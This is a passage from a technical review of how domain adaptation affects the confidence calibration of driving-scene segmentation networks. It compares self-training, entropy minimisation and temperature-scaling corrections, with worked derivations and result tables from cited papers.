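Entropy minimisation can also make the predicted labels less accurate. When Ma and colleagues used it to adapt a classifier to noisy photographs, the classifier predicted a few easy classes too often, although every class was equally common. *Cal-SFDA* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) lists a more extreme result for driving scenes, from a network adapted from GTA5 to Cityscapes by entropy minimisation without further training on the source images. Intersection over union was 82.8 for road and 83.1 for car, but 0.0 for both pavement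 and bicycle. If such a network is certain of its labels, it is wrongly certain about nearly every pavement pixel. ADVENT helps prevent such failures by keeping the labelled game images in training, and Vu and colleagues sometimes added a penalty for classes that became too rare in the predictions.

They also proposed an adversarial version. A discriminator receives a map of $-p_k \log p_k$ for each class, and the segmentation network learns to make its maps for street images look like its maps for game images. This lowers entropy on the target indirectly, by comparing whole layouts instead of lowering each pixel's entropy separately.

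Nobody appears to have published an ECE for a driving-scene network adapted by either entropy minimisation or adversarial alignment. Vu and colleagues measured mIoU. *PseudoCal* (2023) examines the calibration of segmentation networks, but only those trained on GTA5 or SYNTHIA without adaptation. Li and colleagues call the calibration of adapted segmentation networks largely unexplored, and on driving scenes they tested only self-training methods. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) still describes adaptation as typically concerned with accuracy. The argument that these two kinds of adaptation harm calibration therefore rests on the form of the loss and on results from image classification.

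### Why hard pseudo-labels raise confidence

Vu and colleagues point out that their entropy loss is a softened version of training on hard pseudo-labels. The hard version is easier to analyse. Suppose that a large group of grey, flat pixels looks the same to the network, and that its teacher labels all of them road. The teacher is right on 70% of them, and the other 30% are pavement. Let $p$ be the probability that the network gives to road, with the rest on pavement. The loss on the pseudo-labels is

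$$\mathcal{L}_{hard} = -\log p$$

whereas the loss on the true labels, which adaptation does not have, would be

$$\mathcal{L}_{true} = -0.7\log p - 0.3\log(1-p)$$

| Confidence in road | Loss on pseudo-labels | Loss on true labels | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0 points |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.76 | 20 points |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.39 | 29 points |

The loss on the true labels is lowest at a confidence of 0.70, which equals the accuracy. The loss on the pseudo-labels keeps falling until confidence reaches 1, 30 points above the accuracy. The network cannot lower its confidence only on the 30% of pixels whose pseudo-labels are wrong, because it cannot distinguish them from the rest. With soft pseudo-labels from a teacher that gives road a probability of 0.9, the network would also settle at 0.9, with the same 20-point gap as the teacher.

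In practice, training does not reach this limit because the same weights also have to fit the source labels, training ends after a fixed number of steps, and many methods train the network on altered versions of the images, which are harder to label with certainty.

The limit still shows when self-training can harm calibration overall. A network with a confidence of 1 everywhere has an ECE equal to the share of pixels it labels wrongly. The plain GTA5 network that Cygert and colleagues tested on Cityscapes had an ECE of 23.36%, so complete certainty would raise its ECE only if adaptation left more than 23.36% of pixels wrong. Their network trained with colour jitter had an ECE of 6.5%. If adaptation made that network completely certain and 90% accurate, its ECE would rise to 10%.

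### Confirmation bias and early attempts to limit it

So far the teacher has been fixed, but in practice its weights are usually a moving average of those of the network it teaches. Mistakes can then reinforce themselves, a problem researchers call confirmation bias. If the teacher labels a stretch of pavement as road, the network learns to call it road with more confidence. The network's new weights are then averaged into the teacher, which gives the same wrong label with more confidence too.

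Averaging the teacher's weights slows the feedback loop but doesn't stop it. In *Towards Robust Pseudo-Label Learning in Semantic Segmentation*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained three self-training methods for 40,000 steps, and at each step the teacher kept 99.9% of its old weights and took 0.1% from the network. At that rate, the contribution of the teacher's initial weights halves about every 700 steps and is almost nothing long before training ends.

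Filtering pseudo-labels by confidence cannot remove wrong labels that the network already predicts with high confidence. Weighting them by confidence may even reinforce these errors, since a wrong label counts for more as the network's confidence in it grows. Wang, Luo and colleagues give the example of trains, which are rare in street scenes. A network can label them as something else with high confidence and then train on that label. DACS, a self-training method that predates the move to transformers, had an intersection over union of only 0.2 for trains when adapted from GTA5 to Cityscapes.

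Li, Sun and colleagues blame part of the problem on one-hot hard labels, which put all the probability on one class. They instead gave each class a string of 40 bits, with similar classes sharing many bits. A pavement pixel mislabelled as road then still provides correct training on the bits the two classes share. With this change, the mIoU of DACS rose from 52.1 to 54.5 and its score for pavement rose from 39.7 to 71.8, but its score for bicycles fell from 34.0 to 9.8. They also report better calibration. They added two loss terms along with the new labels, so the improvement may not be due to the labels alone.

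An earlier response, the CRST framework that Zou and colleagues proposed in 2019, was to penalise confidence directly. *Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022), a review, says part of their approach smooths one-hot labels into more conservative soft ones. *Two-phase Pseudo Label Densification for Self-training based Domain Adaptation* (2020) writes the self-training loss with a separate term that prevents overconfident predictions on the pseudo-labels. The main purpose was accuracy. According to *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (2020), CRST regularises confidence to limit the spread of errors from noisy pseudo-labels.

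A simple penalty of this kind shows what regularisation can do for calibration. Add to the hard-label loss $\alpha$ times the average of $-\log p_k$ over all $C$ classes. The loss is then lowest when the confidence in the pseudo-label is

$$p = \frac{1 + \alpha/C}{1 + \alpha}$$

With 19 classes and $\alpha = 0.1$, the penalty lowers confidence from 1 to 0.91, which shrinks the gap between confidence and accuracy in the grey pixels from 30 points to 21. Raising $\alpha$ to about 0.46 lowers confidence to 0.70 and closes the gap. But because the penalty is fixed, it doesn't make confidence follow accuracy, and sky pixels that the teacher labels correctly 99% of the time would become underconfident by 29 points.

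*Instance Adaptive Self-Training for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) smooths predictions on pixels that have pseudo-labels, so that the network does not overfit false ones, and minimises entropy on the remaining pixels to sharpen predictions there. The method therefore pushes confidence down where it was high and up where it was low, but has no term that compares confidence with accuracy.

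### Hard and soft labels compared on driving scenes

*DA-Cal* provides the most direct test of the hard-label mechanism in segmentation. Li and colleagues adapted DAFormer, a transformer-based self-training method, from GTA5 to Cityscapes and changed only the kind of pseudo-label used on the target images.

| Pseudo-labels | mIoU | Class-balanced ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 68.3 | 0.1255 |
| Soft | 61.3 | 0.0857 |
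| Hard and soft | 68.6 | 0.1048 |
| Soft, recalibrated during training | 67.5 | 0.0681 |

Replacing hard labels with soft ones cut ECE by about a third, while mIoU fell by 7 points, so better accuracy cannot explain the lower ECE. Both changes are expected under the mechanism, in which hard labels make the network more accurate but also push its confidence further above its accuracy.

However, the experiment compares two ways of adapting a network, and even the hard-label version had a lower ECE than the source-only network. The trade-off is also not strict, since using both kinds of label gave a slightly higher mIoU and a lower ECE than hard labels alone. When Li and colleagues recalibrated soft labels during training, the network came within a point of the hard-label version's mIoU, with little more than half the ECE.

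It is less clear why plain soft labels reduce accuracy so much. Li and colleagues blame poor calibration. They argue that hard and soft labels have the same expected loss when the network is perfectly calibrated, so a large difference in results must mean that it is not. Their proof works if each hard label is drawn at random from the true class probabilities. In the grey-pixel example, 70% of the pixels would then be labelled road and 30% pavement, and the loss would be lowest at a confidence of 0.70. Self-training instead always picks the most probable class, so it labels all of these pixels road. Hard and soft labels would therefore train the network differently even under perfect calibration.

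Another possible reason is that soft labels provide too weak a training signal, since nothing drives the classes further apart once the network matches its teacher. The recovery to 67.5 after recalibration is consistent with both this explanation and Li and colleagues'. It seems to favour theirs, but their method also lowers the temperature where predictions look reliable, which makes those soft labels more like hard ones.

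The numbers look sound, with one exception. In a separate table, Li and colleagues give DAFormer's ECE without recalibration as 0.2289, which is the figure for DACS in their main results. They give 0.1255 for DAFormer in three other places, so 0.2289 is probably a copying error.

Li and colleagues' tests on microscope images further support the idea that adaptation makes mistakes more confident. They used two self-training methods to adapt from electron-microscope images of tissue from a rat to images of tissue from a human, and evaluated both methods on the foreground pixels. NLL rose from 0.83 without adaptation to 1.60 with one method and 1.40 with the other, while the Brier score fell from 0.62 to 0.41 and 0.29, and ECE fell from 0.207 to 0.198 and 0.140. The predictions were better overall, but NLL can rise while the Brier score falls only if some pixels end up with much less probability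 on the true class. On a second pair of microscope datasets, all three measures fell after adaptation, so adaptation does not always raise NLL in segmentation.

### The trade-off reported in Cal-SFDA

Cal-SFDA, a method by Wang, Luo and colleagues, uses calibration to guide self-training. It is source-free, meaning the network first trains on the source images and then adapts without them. This is harder than ordinary domain adaptation because the network no longer has source labels to counteract errors in its pseudo-labels.

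During source training, the method adds ECE itself to the loss. The maximum in the definition of confidence is awkward to optimise, so Wang, Luo and colleagues replace it with a smooth approximation. A small extra network then learns to predict the ECE of each source image from the segmentation network's internal features. On target images, this prediction scales down the confidence of every pixel:

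$$P = (1 - \widehat{\mathrm{ECE}})\,p$$

A confidence of 0.9 in an image with a predicted ECE of 0.2 becomes 0.72. The method ranks the pixels of each predicted class by this score and turns the top 15% into pseudo-labels. Calibration therefore affects which pixels receive a label, but the labels are still hard. Finally, the method selects the most certain network version, measured by lowest entropy on the target images.

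The table shows the results from SYNTHIA to Cityscapes as Wang, Luo and colleagues built up the method. The mIoU covers 16 classes.

| Network | mIoU | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Source-only, ordinary loss | 35.1 | 0.209 |
| Source-only, with ECE in the loss | 37.2 | 0.187 |
| Adapted, first version | 40.0 | 0.178 |
| Adapted, second version | 40.2 | 0.176 |
| Adapted, third version | 40.7 | 0.161 |
| Adapted, with class-weighted cross-entropy | 40.5 | 0.166 |
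| Adapted, with class-weighted symmetric cross-entropy | 43.0 | 0.223 |

Adaptation improved both accuracy and calibration over the source-only networks until the last row. The last step raised mIoU by 2.5 points, to its best value, but it also raised ECE by a third, above that of either source-only network. Wang, Luo and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between performance and calibration when target labels are unavailable.

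The form of the new loss could explain both the gain in accuracy and the loss of calibration, though the experiments do not isolate its effect. Symmetric cross-entropy adds a reversed term, $-\sum_k p_k \log \hat{y}_k$, which swaps the prediction and the pseudo-label. Because a hard label contains zeros, the logarithm of zero is replaced by a finite value, $-A$. The term then equals $A(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the pseudo-label's class, and it pushes that class's logit up with strength $A\,p(1-p)$. This push is weak when $p$ is small, so pseudo-labels that conflict with the network's prediction have little effect through this term. When $p$ is near 0.5, the push is strong and drives confidence towards 1 whether or not the label is right.

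The paper also seems to report two different ECEs for the same source-only network. In the table above, the network trained with ECE in its loss has an ECE of 0.187, so full adaptation raised ECE by 0.036. But when Wang, Luo and colleagues compared ways of choosing which version of the source network to adapt, they reported an ECE of 0.230 for what appears to be the same network, with an mIoU of 37.2 over 16 classes and 43.2 over 13. Compared with that figure, full adaptation lowered ECE by 0.007. Whether Cal-SFDA is an example of adaptation harming calibration depends on which figure is right.

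A difference in how ECE was measured might explain the mismatch. In the comparison of source networks, the network chosen on source performance has an mIoU of 35.0 and an ECE of 0.271, while the ordinary source network in the table has almost the same mIoU, 35.1, but an ECE of 0.209. Both source ECEs are about 0.04 to 0.06 higher in that comparison than in the table. ECE rises by a similar amount, 0.057, in the last step of adaptation. The final figure of 0.223 also appears in a related comparison of adapted networks. If it came from there, and the two comparisons measured ECE differently from the rest of the table, much or all of the reported trade-off would be an artefact. If the whole table used one measure, the last step did worsen calibration, and 0.230 is the figure that needs explaining.

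## The view that adaptation improves calibration along with accuracy

*DA-Cal* also contains the best evidence for the opposite view. For comparison with their method of correcting confidence, Li and colleagues measured adapted networks without the correction, source-only networks, and oracles. The adapted network had a lower ECE than the source-only network in all eight synthetic-to-real comparisons and in the tests on ACDC.

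On this view, adaptation improves calibration because accuracy has more room to rise than confidence. If a source-only network has an accuracy of 60% and a mean confidence of 83%, its confidence can rise by at most 17 points, so an accuracy gain of more than 17 points narrows the gap between the two.

### Calibration error before and after adaptation

The four adaptation methods in the study are all forms of self-training. DACS ran on DeepLabV2, an older convolutional network, and the other three on networks with a transformer backbone called MiT-B5. MIC extends a higher-resolution successor of DAFormer, and DiDA extends MIC. The last column of the table gives the share of the gap between the source-only network and the oracle that adaptation closed:

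$$\text{share closed} = \frac{\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{source-only}} - \mathrm{ECE}_{\text{adapted}}}{\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{source-only}} - \mathrm{ECE}_{\text{oracle}}}$$

All results are for Cityscapes, and ECE is class-balanced.

| Source domain | Method | mIoU, adapted | ECE, source-only | ECE, adapted | ECE, oracle | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA5 | DACS | 51.9 | 0.2937 | 0.2289 | 0.0932 | 32% |
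| GTA5 | DAFormer | 68.3 | 0.2098 | 0.1255 | 0.0632 | 58% |
| GTA5 | MIC | 75.5 | 0.1806 | 0.1042 | 0.0592 | 63% |
| GTA5 | DiDA | 76.8 | 0.1806 | 0.0907 | 0.0592 | 74% |
| SYNTHIA | DACS | 47.9 | 0.3643 | 0.2730 | 0.0932 | 34% |
| SYNTHIA | DAFormer | 60.9 | 0.2705 | 0.1868 | 0.0632 | 40% |
| SYNTHIA | MIC | 67.1 | 0.2359 | 0.1668 | 0.0592 | 39% |
| SYNTHIA | DiDA | 68.6 | 0.2359 | 0.1548 | 0.0592 | 46% |

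The mIoU values for DiDA come from the paper that introduced it, *A Universal Degradation-based Bridging Technique for Domain Adaptive Semantic Segmentation* (Li, Sun and Zhang, 2024). The other figures are from *DA-Cal*.

On GTA5, the more accurate methods closed a larger share of the gap, largely because they started from a lower ECE. The improvement in points was similar everywhere, with ECE falling by between 6.5 and 9.1 points in all eight comparisons. MIC closed a larger share than DAFormer on GTA5 even though its ECE fell by less, 7.6 points compared with 8.4. If every bin was overconfident, DAFormer's 8.4-point fall means that accuracy, averaged over the classes, rose 8.4 points more than confidence did, though confidence may also have risen.

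The SYNTHIA shares are less certain because the oracle figures probably cover 19 classes instead of 16. A lower oracle calibration error would make the gap larger and the shares smaller. But even if that error were zero, the shares would be 25% to 34%, so adaptation closed at least a quarter of the gap in every SYNTHIA comparison.

NLL and the Brier score also fell in all eight comparisons, NLL by 32% to 53% and the Brier score by 18% to 54%. The fall in NLL is informative because NLL rose after adaptation on one pair of microscope datasets in the same study. MIC's Brier score on SYNTHIA after adaptation looks odd. At 0.476, it is higher than DAFormer's 0.441, although MIC is better on mIoU, ECE and NLL.

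The Brier scores also show that none of the adapted networks had become completely certain. If a network is completely certain, its ECE equals its share of wrong pixels, and each wrong pixel has a Brier score of 2. Its Brier score is therefore exactly twice its ECE, including when both are averaged over classes. The eight adapted networks had Brier scores 2.4 to 3.2 times their ECE.

### What keeps self-training from reaching certainty

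Training on hard pseudo-labels alone pushes confidence towards 1. The methods in the table combine these labels with other features that could limit confidence.

One is the labelled source images, which stay in every training batch. Their effect is easiest to see in the earlier example of grey pixels, of which 70% are road and 30% pavement. Suppose the network sees equal numbers of such pixels in game images and street images, and cannot tell the two kinds of image apart. The game pixels have true labels, while the teacher labels all the street pixels road. If the pseudo-labels have weight $q$, the average loss is proportional to

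$$\mathcal{L} = -0.7\log p - 0.3\log(1-p) - q\log p$$

and is lowest at

$$p = \frac{0.7 + q}{1 + q}$$

With $q = 1$, the network settles at a confidence of 0.85, which is 15 points above its accuracy. Without the source labels, its confidence would end up 30 points above its accuracy. Halving the weight of the pseudo-labels lowers confidence to 0.80.

This only works if the network treats game and street pixels alike. A network that can tell them apart could settle at 0.70 on the game pixels and still approach 1 on the street pixels. Mixing the two kinds of image makes them harder to separate. In *DACS*, Tranheden, Olsson and colleagues (2020) cut the pixels of half the classes out of a game image and pasted them onto a street image. They combined the labels in the same way, so a true label for a car could sit next to a pseudo-label for the road behind it. They argue that the network is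 then unlikely to tell the domains apart, because it would have to do so pixel by pixel.

Tranheden and colleagues introduced mixing to stop the network from merging classes. With plain pseudo-labels, their network labelled nearly all pavement as road, and its mIoU was 23.0, compared with 32.9 for source-only training. They suggest that merging happens because both pseudo-labelling and entropy minimisation favour low entropy, and predictions with merged classes have less of it. True labels from the source images restore some of the entropy. To check this explanation, they forced the predictions to follow the true class frequencies of the target images, which a real adaptation method would not know. This also stopped the merging and gave an mIoU of 48.0 without any pasting from game images. A network that merges road and pavement with high confidence is badly calibrated on pavement, so preventing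 this should also help calibration, although Tranheden and colleagues did not measure it.

The weight on the pseudo-labels also limits how far self-training raises the network's confidence. *DAFormer* (Hoyer, Dai and Van Gool, 2021) gives each target image a single weight, equal to the share of its pixels on which the teacher's confidence is above 0.968. If half the pixels pass, every pseudo-label in the image counts half. This reduces the influence of images on which the teacher is unsure, but does not separate doubtful pixels from reliable ones within an image. The limit also weakens as the teacher grows more confident, whether or not the teacher is right. In the grey-pixel example, raising the weight $q$ from 0.5 to 1 raises the network's confidence from 0.80 to 0.85. The weight has this effect only when the loss also includes source labels, because a loss made up only of pseudo-labels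 is lowest at a confidence of 1 whatever its weight.

The averaged teacher only slows the feedback between a network and its own mistakes, which gives the source labels more time to correct them. The teacher may not be needed to improve calibration. The published DACS algorithm takes pseudo-labels directly from the network being trained, and if Li and colleagues ran it in that form, its ECE fell without an averaged teacher.

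In *MIC*, Hoyer, Dai and colleagues (2022) hid 70% of each target image in square patches and trained the network to label the whole image, while the teacher received the full image. This could limit confidence even with hard labels. If the visible surroundings are the same in ten images and the teacher labels the hidden area as road in eight of them, the network's loss is lowest at a confidence of 0.8. But this limit applies only to hidden patches, and the deployed network receives the full image, so it can be as certain as the teacher was.

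DiDA adds random noise to both source and target images, at up to 100 levels of strength. Stronger noise removes more fine texture, which makes game and street images look more alike. The network trains on the noisy images with true labels for the source and pseudo-labels for the target. In the grey-pixel example, this should make the source labels a better check on target confidence. An extra encoder, used only during training, receives the noise level and helps restore features that the noise has damaged.

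Several experiments removed one of these features, all with GTA5 as the source and Cityscapes as the target:

| Feature | Change | mIoU with feature | mIoU after change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing of the two domains | Mix street images only with each other | 52.1 | 35.1 |
| Averaged teacher, in MIC | Use the current network's predictions | 70.6 | 69.9 |
| Weight on pseudo-labels, in MIC | Count all pseudo-labels fully | 70.6 | 69.0 |
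| Hidden patches, in MIC | Show the network the whole image | 70.6 | 50.6 |

None of these experiments measured calibration. They show that mixing and hidden patches matter greatly for accuracy, while the averaged teacher and the weight matter much less, at least in MIC's part of the training. A feature with little effect on accuracy could still have a large effect on confidence. No experiment in these papers removes the labelled source images from an otherwise unchanged method. *DA-Cal* compares ways of mixing images, but only with its own correction switched on, so the comparison does not show how mixing affects an uncorrected network.

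### How much of the improvement comes from adaptation

Li and colleagues write that adaptation methods narrow the performance gap but "fail to show corresponding improvements in calibration quality". This is less favourable than their table suggests. Calibration does improve in their results, so the statement is more accurate if it means that calibration improves less than accuracy.

The mIoU figures from *DAFormer* support the second reading. For DeepLabV2, *DAFormer* reports 34.3 for source-only training, 54.2 after DACS-style self-training, and 72.1 for the oracle. Adaptation therefore closed 53% of the mIoU gap, while DACS closed 32% of the ECE gap. For the DAFormer network, adaptation raised mIoU from 45.6 to 68.3, with an oracle at 77.6, which closed about 71% of the mIoU gap, compared with 58% of the ECE gap. These comparisons are rough because the mIoU and ECE figures come from different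 training runs and the 45.6 belongs to a network with a slightly different decoder.

A bigger problem is that the appendix to *DA-Cal* doesn't state whether the source-only networks used the same image augmentation and other source-side techniques as the adapted networks. It describes them only as networks trained on the source domain and tested directly on the target. In experiments by Cygert and colleagues, colour jitter alone cut the ECE of a GTA5-trained network from 23% to 7%, although that was a pixel-weighted ECE on a different network. If Li and colleagues trained their source-only networks without such techniques, part of the improvement in the table comes from better source training rather than from the use of target images.

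DAFormer includes two techniques of this kind. One shows the network source images with rare classes more often. The other keeps its features for objects such as buses and trains close to those it learned from ImageNet photographs. Hoyer and colleagues tested both with and without self-training:

| Training | Without the two techniques | With the two techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Source images only | 45.6 | 50.7 |
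| With self-training | 58.2 | 66.2 |

mIoU rose by 20.6 points from the weakest network to the strongest, and the two techniques provided 5.1 of those points without any target images. The experiment did not measure ECE. Techniques that help rare classes could strongly affect a class-balanced ECE.

The source-only networks also differ between methods. DAFormer and MIC both use the MiT-B5 backbone, but their source-only ECEs on GTA5 are 0.2098 and 0.1806. This is likely because DAFormer trains on street images at half their original size, while MIC keeps the full size. The difference of 2.9 points, which involves no adaptation, is about a third of the reduction that adaptation achieved for DAFormer. The fairest comparison is therefore between MIC and DiDA, which share a source-only network and an oracle. On GTA5, DiDA lowered ECE from 0.1042 to 0.0907, and in Li, Sun and Zhang's experiments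 it raised mIoU from 75.9 to 76.8.

The choice of network affected calibration about as much as adaptation did. On GTA5, DACS lowered the convolutional network's ECE from 0.2937 to 0.2289, but the source-only transformer used for DAFormer already had an ECE of 0.2098. The transformer was probably less accurate than the adapted DACS network, judging by the source-only mIoU of 45.6 that Hoyer and colleagues measured with the same backbone. On SYNTHIA, the source-only transformer was also better calibrated than the adapted DACS network, but only barely, with an ECE of 0.2705 compared with 0.2730.

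The result could also depend on how Li and colleagues averaged ECE over classes. They took the mean of the per-class values but did not specify whether they grouped pixels by true class or predicted class. Suppose a network labels all the grey pixels road with a confidence of 0.70, and 70% of them are road and the rest pavement. Its ordinary ECE is zero. If the pixels are grouped by true class, the road pixels are all correct, which gives a gap of 0.30, and the pavement pixels are all wrong, which gives a gap of 0.70. The class-balanced ECE would be 0.50, even though the network's confidence exactly matches its accuracy. With that grouping, more accurate labels can lower ECE without making confidence any more reliable. Grouping by predicted class avoids this problem.

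The results also cover only self-training, so they don't establish how entropy minimisation affects calibration. They don't conflict with the finding of Wang, Long and colleagues that feature alignment raised calibration error in image classification, because none of the four methods relies mainly on alignment. Hoyer and colleagues report an mIoU of about 44 on GTA5 for both adversarial alignment and entropy minimisation with DeepLabV2. This gain of about 10 points over the source-only network in *DAFormer* is half the gain from self-training. When accuracy rises less, a rise in confidence is more likely to cancel the benefit to calibration.

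All eight comparisons come from one research group, which reports a single value for each network and no spread between training runs. Results can vary noticeably between runs, as in *DAFormer*, where the source-only mIoU of DeepLabV2 had a standard deviation of 2.2 points over three runs. Variation of that size is unlikely to explain all eight falls, but it could change the shares.

Cal-SFDA, from another group, only partly supports this view. When Wang, Luo and colleagues adapted a network from SYNTHIA to Cityscapes, ECE first fell by 14%, compared with 25% to 34% for the four methods in *DA-Cal* on the same datasets. In Cal-SFDA's final version, ECE rose above its starting value, if all the figures used the same measure. Cal-SFDA adapts without source images, so it lacks the true labels that limit confidence in the grey-pixel example. This could explain the weaker result, but Cal-SFDA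 also differs from the other methods in its network, loss and choice of pseudo-labels.

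## The view that calibration needs its own correction

The third view is that accuracy under domain shift and calibration are separate properties, so a developer has to correct and check the confidence of every network, adapted or not. De Jorge and colleagues found no clear link between robustness and calibration in driving scenes, although an earlier study of image classifiers found one.

The simplest argument for the view is that temperature scaling changes a network's confidence without changing its predicted labels, so two networks can produce identical segmentations with very different calibration errors. Accuracy still matters because it determines how large the correction has to be. The practical problem is finding the right correction without target labels. PseudoCal and DA-Cal use unlabelled target images to find it, while older methods use only labelled source images.

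### One temperature fitted on source images

The cheapest method is to fit a temperature on held-out source images and keep it on the target. It works if the same logits are equally reliable in both domains. Suppose that on a large group of pixels the road logit exceeds the pavement logit by $d$, the other classes have almost no probability, and a share $a$ of the pixels is road. The temperature that makes confidence equal accuracy is

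$$T = \frac{d}{\ln\frac{a}{1-a}}$$

With $d = 3$, the uncorrected confidence is 0.95. If 92% of these pixels are road in the source images, the right temperature is 1.23. If only 70% are road in the target images, it is 3.54. Applying the source temperature to the target images lowers confidence to 0.92, which reduces the gap between confidence and accuracy only from 25 points to 22.

A source-fitted temperature therefore corrects only the overconfidence the network already had on the source. The GTA5 network that Cygert and colleagues trained without colour jitter or style transfer had an ECE of 0.16% on GTA5, so a temperature fitted there would probably be close to 1 and leave its 23.36% ECE on Cityscapes almost unchanged. A network that was underconfident on the source would get a temperature below 1, which would worsen its overconfidence on the target.

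De Jorge and colleagues fitted a temperature on images from some of the Cityscapes validation cities and tested it on the other cities, on IDD and on ACDC. Calibration improved overall, most for the SegFormer transformers, which had been the worst calibrated on Cityscapes. On IDD and ACDC the relative gains were marginal, and ECE stayed far above its Cityscapes level. After the correction, more accurate transformers tended to be better calibrated under shift, but the least accurate ResNets were generally the best calibrated of the ResNets.

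Kirscher, Kahl and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation*. They fitted several corrections on 50 clean Cityscapes images and applied them, without refitting, to Cityscapes images with added noise, blur, brightness, compression or fog. Their base model averaged the logits of five networks.

| Test images | ECE, uncorrected | ECE, one temperature | ECE, local temperature scaling |
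|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.058 | 0.012 | 0.016 |
| Mild corruption | 0.062 | 0.038 | 0.040 |
| Strong corruption | 0.124 | 0.071 | 0.072 |

A single temperature removed 79% of the calibration error on clean images and 43% under strong corruption. This result probably differs from de Jorge and colleagues' because the model was already overconfident on clean images. Its fitted temperature therefore lowered confidence substantially on both clean and corrupted images. Most of the networks that de Jorge and colleagues tested had an ECE below 1% on Cityscapes, so there was little to correct there and little correction to carry over to shifted images. The artificial corruptions are probably also a milder shift than ACDC.

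### A temperature for each kind of image

If a single temperature suits only one kind of image, a developer could fit several. Gong and colleagues proposed this for image classification, and de Jorge and colleagues extended it to segmentation. The method clusters the calibration images by the features the network extracts from them and fits one temperature per cluster. A new image gets the temperature of the nearest cluster. De Jorge and colleagues used 16 clusters because results changed little with more.

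The method assumes that every new image resembles one of the clusters. To test this, de Jorge and colleagues built the clusters from three different sets of labelled images. With Cityscapes images alone, ECE on IDD and ACDC improved only slightly. Random changes to the colour, brightness and contrast of the Cityscapes images made the clusters more varied but did not reliably help. With a mixture of Cityscapes, IDD and ACDC images, ECE fell significantly, in most cases to about the level of a correction fitted on the target. Night images from ACDC matched clusters of other night images with the mixture, whereas the Cityscapes clusters contained nothing similar.

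The mixture requires labelled images from the target, which a developer who needs domain adaptation does not have. De Jorge and colleagues point out that anyone who had them could also use them to retrain the network.

Using more clusters did not always lower ECE, even on the images used to fit the temperatures. De Jorge and colleagues prove that this can happen. For example, two clusters might have equally many pixels, all in the same confidence bin, with confidence 10 points below accuracy in the first cluster and 10 points above it in the second. ECE is then 10% within each cluster but zero overall, because the two gaps cancel inside the bin. If new temperatures leave both clusters overconfident by 5 points, ECE halves within each cluster but rises from zero to 5% overall.

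The example shows a weakness in ECE as much as in clustering. A car that encountered only one of the two kinds of scene would have more reliable confidence after the change. Averaging the ECE of individual images, as Kirscher and colleagues did, avoids some of this cancellation. If the images are the same size, this average is never lower than the ECE computed over all their pixels together.

### A temperature for each pixel

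Local temperature scaling trains a small calibration network that takes the image and its logits and outputs a temperature for each pixel. Training minimises NLL on labelled source images, while the segmentation network stays fixed. Since all the logits of a pixel are divided by the same temperature, the pixel's predicted label does not change.

This correction could transfer better than a single temperature because it can learn where errors occur. If predictions at blurred edges are unreliable in the source images, the calibration network can learn to raise the temperature there, and it may do the same for blurred edges in fog. But the calibration network is also trained on source images, so the temperatures it predicts can be wrong under domain shift too.

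In the experiments by de Jorge and colleagues, local scaling fitted on Cityscapes was clearly the best correction under shift, especially on ACDC. For some networks, it did better on ACDC than a single temperature fitted with ACDC labels. On Cityscapes, a single temperature worked best. Training the calibration network on images from all three datasets lowered ECE further on IDD and ACDC but raised it on Cityscapes, possibly because the images with the largest errors dominated the loss.

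De Jorge and colleagues also tested the calibration network with only the image or only the logits as input. On Cityscapes, the logits alone worked best for most segmentation networks. On ACDC, the image alone did better than the logits alone, although results varied between architectures. The image therefore seems to contain information useful for calibration that the logits lack. In the Indian street scenes of IDD, the calibration network picked out auto-rickshaws and billboards, which are not among the Cityscapes classes.

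Local scaling also made misclassified pixels on ACDC easier to tell from correctly classified ones, which neither a single temperature nor clustering did significantly.

Other researchers have had less success with the method. Wang, Gong and Wang (2022), in *On Calibrating Semantic Segmentation Models*, trained five networks on SYNTHIA without adaptation, corrected their calibration using source labels, and tested them on Cityscapes. The ECE in the table below is averaged over images.

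| Network | No correction | One temperature | Local scaling | Three-network ensemble | Selective scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SegFormer-B5 | 0.286 | 0.264 | 0.288 | 0.284 | 0.218 |
| Segmenter-L | 0.254 | 0.235 | 0.280 | 0.252 | 0.203 |
| K-Net with DeepLab | 0.311 | 0.298 | 0.305 | 0.309 | 0.241 |
| K-Net with Swin-L | 0.281 | 0.273 | 0.288 | 0.279 | 0.226 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.287 | 0.267 | 0.299 | 0.284 | 0.211 |

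Local scaling raised ECE for four of the five networks, while a single temperature lowered it for all five. One possible reason is that the calibration network learned from computer-generated images, where blurred or unfamiliar surfaces look different than they do in photographs. De Jorge and colleagues, in contrast, fitted and tested their correction on photographs.

The shift cannot be the whole explanation, because local scaling also raised ECE for all five networks when Wang and colleagues trained, corrected and tested them on BDD. They used only 50 BDD images for calibration and suggest that the method needs more. But Kirscher and colleagues also used 50 images, and local scaling cut their model's ECE on clean images from 0.058 to 0.016. The method seems to depend heavily on how well the calibration network is trained.

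Kirscher and colleagues identified one avoidable source of instability. Adding the same number to all the logits of a pixel leaves its probabilities unchanged, so (4, 2, 1) and (14, 12, 11) describe the same prediction. The original calibration network takes raw logits as input, so it can assign different temperatures to these identical predictions. Kirscher and colleagues instead gave it the logarithms of the probabilities, which are the same for both. Under strong corruption, this lowered ECE from 0.072 to 0.063, slightly below the 0.071 obtained with a single temperature.

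### Softening only the likely errors

Selective scaling, which Wang and colleagues proposed, uses a small classifier to guess whether each pixel's label is wrong. The classifier trains on labelled source images and sees only the pixel's class probabilities. The method then divides the logits of suspected errors by a temperature above 1 and leaves the other pixels alone:

$$p = \begin{cases} \mathrm{softmax}(z/T_1), \; T_1 > 1 & \text{if the classifier suspects an error} \\ \mathrm{softmax}(z) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

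Selective scaling cut ECE by 20% to 26% on SYNTHIA to Cityscapes, compared with 3% to 8% for a single temperature, and by 20% to 23% on BDD to Cityscapes. It was the best correction for every network in both tests. Still, its lowest ECE on SYNTHIA to Cityscapes was 0.203, so most of the error remained.

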